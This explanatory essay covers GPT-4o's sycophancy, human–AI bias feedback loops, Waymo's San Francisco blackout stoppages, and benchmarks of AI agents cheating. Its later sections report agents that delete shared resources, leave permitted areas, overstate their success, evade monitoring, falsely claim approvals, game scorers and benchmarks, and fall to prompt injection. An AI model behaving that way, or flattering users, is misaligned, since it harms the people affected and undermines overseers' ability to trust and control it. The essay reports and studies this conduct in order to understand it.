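Training favours the flattering reply once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. If two changes each added 20 percentage points to that weight, a team that tested them one at a time would see no problem, but together they would make training favour the flattering reply. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more flattering.

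Independent reports such as *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update* confirm the complaints and the withdrawal, but the explanation of the cause comes only from OpenAI. The company did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs data, which would have isolated the effect of that data. Still, OpenAI blamed its own training and its own decision to launch, which makes its account somewhat easier to believe than one that cleared its model.

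### Why approval is a poor measure of benefit

A thumbs-up records what someone thought of a reply at the time. The person with the gadget may enjoy the encouragement today and regret resigning in six months, when nobody will ask them to rate the original reply. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

People may also prefer replies that make them behave worse. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research that Cheng and colleagues published in Science in 2026. Sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, yet increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. A company that trained a chatbot on those preferences would be rewarding the replies that cause this harm.

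Ratings are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored its users would miss many ordinary errors. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A developer could use complaints to find faults without rewarding every reply that pleases someone. This would not remove the problem entirely, since people also complain about unwelcome truths.

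### What the tests missed

OpenAI's standard tests before the launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update.

The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it measured approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Approval was probably also what had distorted the training, so a more flattering model could do better in the test for the same reason it did better in training. The expert testers could notice the problem because they were judging something other than whether they liked the replies.

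OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned specific tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for users, and more weight on long-term satisfaction. It planned to let users choose among several ChatGPT personalities, which gives people more control but could also let someone who enjoys flattery get more of it.

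### How a small preference can grow

In the feedback loop, the model produces a reply, the user reacts, and the company stores the reaction as data. Training on that data changes the model, which then produces the next replies. Pedreschi (2025) describes a potentially endless loop of this kind, in which users' choices supply training data and the resulting models shape users' later preferences.

Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user and half are candid. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the agreeing replies and 50% of the candid ones. Out of 200 replies, 60 agreeing and 50 candid ones get a thumbs-up. If the company trains the next model to imitate only those 110 replies, 60/110 = 54.5% of its replies will agree. Each round multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 60/50 = 1.2, so after *n* rounds the odds are 1.2ⁿ to 1.

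The first column of results below follows this rule. In the second, a fifth of the training examples in every round come from a fixed set in which half the replies agree. In the third, users gradually tire of agreement and no longer prefer it once 70% of replies agree.

| Round | Approved replies only | One-fifth fixed examples | Users tire of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
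| 1 | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% | 64% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% | 68% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% | 70% |

The runaway growth depends on users' preference staying the same however much agreement they get, and on nothing outside the loop pulling the model back. If either condition fails, the share can settle, but not at the original 50%. A company that looked only at the latest rounds might mistake a stable 66% for normal.

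The speed of a feedback loop depends on how often the model changes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so 20 rounds at that pace would take four years. A hiring model that retrains daily would complete 20 rounds in under three weeks. Grok's loop through posts needed no training and could complete a round within minutes.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, so the incident shows at most one turn of the loop, from users' ratings to a more flattering model, and is not an example of runaway growth. Nobody knows how users would have rated the update over several months.

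### People who learn a machine's bias

The calculation assumes that users' tastes are fixed, except that they may grow tired of flattery. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether working with a biased AI changes people's judgement, using experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. They then had new participants judge each group of faces, see the model's answer and decide whether to change their own.

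The new participants started without a bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with the model, they chose it 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures include only their first answers, given before they saw the model's choices for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

People who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased. Part of the difference came from whose answers participants believed they were seeing. When the researchers presented the same model's answers as a person's, the rate in the last block was 55.3%.

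The model had amplified a small bias because its training labels were noisy, as the researchers showed by training it on different sets.

| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, with a small bias added | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers, 63% correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a small bias added | 3 points | 50 points |

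With random labels, the faces don't help predict the answer, so the best strategy is to predict "more sad" every time. This is right 53% of the time and produces the largest possible bias. The small bias has little influence when the labels are correct, because the faces then provide the answer. Thumbs ratings are noisy too, so a chatbot might magnify a slight preference for agreement in the same way, but the experiment used a simple image classifier and doesn't establish this.

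Glickman and Sharot did not train another model on responses from the newly biased participants, so they did not measure whether the bias would keep growing. Each condition in the face experiment had only 50 participants, and it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The task was also artificial, but a further experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

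Dohnány et al. argue that a similar process could reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people over long conversations with chatbots. They propose an explanation of how this harm could arise, whereas the experiments measured small shifts in ordinary judgements.

An accurate AI had the opposite effect in another task, in which 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct answer, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with the biased one increased their overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and the overestimate reached 5.0 points in a follow-up in which people used only that algorithm for longer. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence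 of the two was the same.

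## Driverless taxis in a city power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The traffic lights there went dark, and some driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at junctions to wait for help. This problem followed a change in the taxis' surroundings, whereas Grok's antisemitic posts and GPT-4o's flattery followed changes that the companies themselves had made.

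### What happened on 20 December

Most of the figures come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), incorrectly give the number of stops as the number of cars, describing more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

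Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure must count crossings rather than separate signals, because the outage disabled only hundreds of signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo denies, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

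The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of itself, the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The timeline below combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
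| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

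The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another stopped Waymo delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked after the suspension, which stopped new rides but did not free the cars already stuck.

Nobody knows how much of the evening's disruption was due to Waymo. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many because its staff had more urgent work. But dead traffic lights would have jammed the streets anyway, and most of the extra emergency calls that day had nothing to do with Waymo. The ambulance is a clearer case because the dispatch records identify the car that stopped it.

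### Why so many cars asked for help at once

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until someone answers. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the assistants advise the cars but do not steer them, and only a separate team in the United States can move a stopped car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars.

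On a normal day, one car might request help with a double-parked lorry and another, an hour later, with a fallen branch. The outage caused hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason within a few hours. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and wrote that they had worked well in smaller outages. If 50 cars each need a minute of help every five minutes, ten assistants are enough. But Waymo kept the checks as its fleet grew, which increased the number of requests a large outage could produce.

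### A queue of 800 cars

The average number of busy assistants is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each answer takes. Suppose there are 800 cars and an answer takes one minute. If each car asks once an hour, there are 800/60 = 13.3 requests a minute, so about 13 assistants are busy at a time. If each car asks every five minutes, there are 800/5 = 160 requests a minute, and the service needs 160 assistants.

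Seventy assistants can keep up until each car asks for help about once every 11 minutes (800/70 = 11.4). Few cars wait until requests reach that rate, after which the queue grows quickly. This may partly explain why Waymo saw no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours of the outage but had a serious backlog at 5 p.m.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car makes no new requests. The table shows where the numbers settle if requests are evenly spaced and each car drives for four minutes after an answer before making another request.

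| Assistants | Cars driving | Cars getting an answer | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 640 | 160 | 0 | 0 minutes |
| 120 | 480 | 120 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| 70 | 280 | 70 | 450 | 6.4 minutes |
| 40 | 160 | 40 | 600 | 15 minutes |

With 70 assistants, 520 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment, although every car is following its instructions and every assistant is working at full speed. The Mars lander that Leveson describes crashed in a similar way, even though each of its parts met its requirements.

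Conditions on real streets are worse than in this calculation, because stopped cars block each other. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if remote helpers handle each car separately. Congestion can also create confusing situations that lead to more requests for help.

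Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the problems started. An earlier suspension would probably have prevented some of the harm, since the ambulance set out 41 minutes before the company suspended the service.

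Software can contribute to a harm without malfunctioning. Waymo has since given its cars information about which areas have lost power, so that they ask for confirmation less often. If that works, it would have made the December jam smaller, even with the same number of cars and assistants. The cars' need for confirmation therefore contributed to the jam, as did the number of assistants, the late suspension and the outage itself.

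### Safeguards that fail on the same day

When a Waymo car got stuck, a remote assistant could advise it, first responders could call a hotline, and a crew could come and fetch it. The outage strained all three at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that a surge in requests had delayed both the remote assistance and the hotline, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transport authority (SFCTA). Recovery crews had to drive through the same gridlock. Cars also need a connection to reach a remote assistant, and the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

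Engineers call this common-cause failure. When one event can disable several safeguards, multiplying their separate failure rates understates the risk, as it does with the holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model. The table shows by how much for two safeguards that each fail on 1% of days.

| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from a shared event | Chance that both fail on a given day | Compared with independent failures |
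|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 11 times as likely |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 50 times as likely |
| All | 1 in 100 | 100 times as likely |

In the third row, the shared event happens on 0.5% of days, and each safeguard also fails by itself on about 0.5% of the other days. A company with records only from those other days would multiply 0.5% by 0.5% and expect both to fail about once in 40,000 days, but they actually both fail about once in 200. Adding a third safeguard that the same event defeats would barely reduce that rate. A safeguard that needs neither staff nor a phone network, such as a car that can reliably park itself out of the way, would help more.

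Checks on how the remote assistants work may not reveal the problem either. In November, a month before the outage, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its remote assistance programme and found that it followed the industry's best practice. But assistants who are well trained to handle individual requests may still be too few for a surge. An earlier emergency had already shown a problem with the hotline. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

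### Whether the cars were right to stop

For each car, stopping may well have been the safer choice. Waymo (2024) had explained that its cars may stop if their software assesses this as safest, even when an assistant has given advice. Waiting usually delays other people by a few minutes, which is less serious than the risk of misjudging a dark junction and killing a pedestrian. But the harm caused by stopping depends on how many other cars have stopped and whether an ambulance is behind them, and a rule designed for one car at a time does not account for this.

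A car can also pull over before it stops. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies say their cars are often designed to do this if they cannot reach an assistant in time. The senator's staff point out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help, which would be hard in gridlock.

Waymo's remedy involves a trade-off, since cars that send fewer requests to remote assistants also get fewer human checks. How much protection is lost depends on how good the checks were. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case doesn't show that the checks are useless, but they are hard to judge because all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

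### Fewer crashes and blocked ambulances

Waymo says that its cars have had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, that is a large benefit, and it applies every day, not only in a blackout. But the figure covers only crashes, so it leaves out a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (A Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars bring fewer of the risks that come with human drivers but create new problems, including disrupted emergency responses.

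Human drivers block ambulances too, but a firefighter can shout at them to move. With a driverless car, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior microphone, and may have to move the car themselves if that fails. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved during the outage, while the city counts at least four incidents.

A larger disaster could change the balance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require a company that responded poorly to a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, start fires and block roads at the same time, when delays to fire engines would matter most. Crash statistics from ordinary days are of little use in judging that risk, because common-cause failures are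 rare on such days.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with other changes to the road. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo replied that the incidents near one of these zones, on Highway 101, involved no injuries or collisions.

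### What changed after the outage

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication that evening. Besides telling its cars about blackouts, it has set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner. It also gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It said it could bring in more staff during a major incident, but did not say how many.

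The company was slow to release data. In January it told the regulator that the number of stoppages was confidential, and it published the total three weeks later. The city still did not know where each taxi had stopped or for how long, which it would need to know to plan emergency routes.

Since July 2026, state law has required operators to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The city also wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. The regulator's proposed decision of September 2026, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on emergency plans, although the proceeding remains open.

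Waymo's cars later had problems other than dark traffic signals. In July 2026, Waymos stuck in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Information about power cuts would not have helped them. In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and suspended the service at about 11 a.m. on the 18th, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026).

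Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms, and the mayor welcomed the decision (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping early works whatever the cause of the trouble, as long as someone foresees it. A forecast gave Waymo days to prepare for the storms, but a substation fire or an earthquake happens without that warning.

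## The same test scenarios given to different models

Waymo's cars ran into trouble when their surroundings changed, but a test can also keep the surroundings fixed and change the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published such a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. The models worked as agents, which means they could take actions over many steps, such as running commands or deleting files, without a person approving each one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of those scores with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

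| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the first model and the last is far too large to be due to chance. The developer is a poor predictor of a model's result, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

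How much the model matters depends on which two models you compare. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra lowers the cheating rate by 62 percentage points, while replacing Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra lowers it by 3.3 points. Similarly, in the spam filter experiment, how much the users mattered depended on which users were compared.

### What counted as cheating

Each scenario gives an agent an ordinary task that it can also finish, or appear to finish, improperly. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

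The 25 scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Every scenario has equal weight in the average. A model that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario, and nowhere else, scores 1/5 × 1/25 = 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. The order among the best models is therefore uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

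The scores also depend on how cheating is identified. NIST, which has searched old test records for cheating, warns that its counts show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. Its staff checked each case the tool detected, but the tool could have missed others.

Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also means outsiders cannot easily judge how realistic the scenarios are. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. The tests may not compare models alone, because testers usually reach a closed model through its developer's service, which can include filters.

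### When there is no honest way to finish

Gray Swan ran its cheating benchmark on another model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the results by scenario, so one model can be compared across situations.

| Situation | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Hacking exercise that the agent can solve within the permitted area | 0 of 5 |
| Hacking exercise that it can solve only by leaving the permitted area | 4 of 5 |
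| Shortcut through a permissions bug that would harm a third party | 1 of 5 |
| Shortcut through a weak administrator password that would harm a third party | 3 of 5 |
| Task that it can finish only by overwriting a resource other people share | 3 of 5 |
| Insecure fix, found on an internal forum, that passes the tests | 6 of 44 |

In the second situation, an honest agent would stop and report that it could not finish. Beam left the permitted area in four of five runs, although it had never done so when it could win within the rules. Five runs is a small sample, but if Beam were equally likely to leave the area in both versions, all four violations would fall in the impossible version only about one time in 42.

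A model's average score therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the testers include. Suppose model P cheats in 2% of tasks it can finish honestly and 80% of those it can't, while model Q cheats in 10% and 30%. In a test with equal numbers of both, P cheats 41% of the time and Q 20%, so Q looks safer. In an office where only one task in a hundred can't be finished honestly, the same models rank the other way, with P cheating 2.8% of the time and Q 10.2%.

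*BAITBENCH* (2026), which gave seven agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts, suggests that the choice of task can affect cheating about as much as the choice of model. Cheating rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% across models and from 16.3% to 82.5% across types of task. Both ranges depend on what was tested, since adding an unusually honest model would widen the first and adding an unusually tempting task would widen the second.

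*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included severe cases of agents overstating their success, and about 2% included severe cases of agents evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. These figures are lower than most of Gray Swan's, but they count only severe cases and come from a different mix of models, tasks and users, so they can't be used to convert a tracker score into a rate for everyday work.

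### Whether a model can be safe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, and the dangerous part may be a link that the sender adds later. A model that refused every such request would also refuse honest businesses.

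In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), of Delft University of Technology, applied a similar argument to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. He relied on Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system. He noted that the experts conceded that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that they recommended system safety methods. But the executive summary omitted these methods, and most of the report concerned technical fixes.

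According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), safety and security are often confused in discussions of AI risk. Safety means that society tolerates the remaining risk, while security means that something stays within limits set by its owner. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people are safe from guns depends on laws, training and habits. Singhal argues that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly deliver security, because the companies choose the limits and then judge whether their models stay within them. A company could therefore follow its framework fully while people remained at risk.

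The opposing view is that a model's abilities and tendencies limit what it can do in any setting. This view is most convincing when few people are able to stop the model from causing harm. A recruiter can reject a bad recommendation, but nobody may be watching when an agent deletes another team's file. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer, and that agents from the same test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The failed isolation was a fault in the setting, but agents without the skill to break into another company's computers could not have done so in any setting.

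A model's own behaviour matters more once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said that companies hosting such models for their own staff want to know that "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". The four open-weight models in the tracker cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

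Good default behaviour protects mainly against accidents, though. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can retrain it to remove that behaviour, so the risk from such a person depends more on the model's capabilities than on its defaults.

### What the tracker does to each side

None of these critics claims that the model hardly matters, a view the tracker rules out. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary but denies that they are sufficient. He also gives a good reason to care about them. Every copy of a model shares its flaws, so one flaw can reach all the services built on it at once. This would be a common-cause failure like San Francisco's blackout, with the model as the shared cause.

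Beam's results count against the idea that each model has a fixed tendency to cheat, and so do experiments that changed only the instructions. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, so the effect of the instructions depended on the model.

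Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, rising to 94% when the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for a single agent would therefore give a firm little assurance about hundreds of agents that share a record of their work.

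The second side is right that a model's abilities set an upper limit on what it does, but its tendencies don't. A model that can't find a way out of its test environment won't leave it, however strong the incentive. Beam could leave, and whether it did depended on the situation. Giving a model better tools or more time also raises the limit set by its abilities.

Models rank differently on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file to try to take control of an agent. The tracker's ranking is therefore not a ranking of safety in general. InternetUA reports that two Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time over 15 attacks, although Google's Gemini 4 models had cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

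So a buyer can use the tracker to rule out a model that cheats in most runs, but not to conclude that a service built on a better model will be safe.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own models, and outside evaluators review parts of these reports. In May, one evaluator, METR (2026), reviewed the section on automated research. In October, METR reviewed another section, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

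METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

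This supports the view that the model matters, since a property of the model accounted for most of the result. But developers are trying harder to change that property than any other. The table assumes that a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something terrible, be capable of it, and get past the safeguards, and it multiplies invented probabilities for these three conditions.

| | Limited model | Capable model | Capable model with better safeguards |
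|---|---|---|---|
| It makes an attempt | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| It is capable of succeeding | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe | 0.02% | 1% | 0.02% |

The capable model is no more malicious than the limited one, but its risk is 50 times as high. To reduce the risk to the limited model's level through safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 40% to 0.8%. This estimate is optimistic, because a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards.

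Better training could reduce the first row instead, but newer models do not always do better. The UK's AI Security Institute compared three OpenAI models in simulated security tests and found that the newest, GPT-6 Astra, made unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers had switched off the filters that block such activity, so they measured the model rather than the service. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in Gray Swan's tracker. The model may have improved, or the two tests may have measured different things.

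A good score may also mean that the model has learned what tests look like. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Private scenarios like Gray Swan's make gaming harder but don't rule it out, since a model could learn to recognise tests in general. A developer that can no longer argue that its model is safe because its abilities are limited would need evidence that holds up against this objection.

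### Safety cases that name the setting

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear operators and railways have long used them. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, adapts the method to advanced AI and distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could cause one, or that AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely on the basis of the first argument.

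The argument from controls shows why the case has to include the setting. Suppose a firm argues that its coding agent is safe because it has no internet access and a person approves every change before it goes live. That argument fails if the firm connects the agent to the internet, and it doesn't apply to the same model on someone else's computer. The firm also has to show that the software enforces the approval. Zhang and colleagues found agents that merged code without authorisation and falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, so a written rule would be weak evidence.

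The case should also include the number of copies, because a safeguard that works for a few may fail for hundreds, as Waymo's confirmation checks did.

Some government tests now include more of the setting in which a model is used. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore on agents with access to tools such as email, documents and databases. Most earlier research studied attackers who trick an agent into revealing secrets. The two institutes used harmless requests, because an agent can also send private information to the wrong person while trying to help.

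### The same answer for different users

A test can also vary the person who receives the output. Kempermann and colleagues did this in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), using advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote profiles of users with different degrees of vulnerability. Evaluators rated the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, with or without knowing the user's circumstances.

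Evaluators rated the same answers as safer when they knew nothing about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) once evaluators knew the user's circumstances. For example, advice to count every calorie may suit most people who want to lose weight, but it could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

In a second study, the researchers added the details about their situation that people said they would disclose to a chatbot. Unlike in the medical trial, the model received these details, but the safety scores still did not improve significantly.

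The ratings are judgements of advice that nobody followed, so they don't show how many people it would harm. But they show that a single safety score for an answer can hide large differences in how safe it is for different people. To find these differences, a developer has to tell its evaluators more about the user than the user would tell the chatbot.
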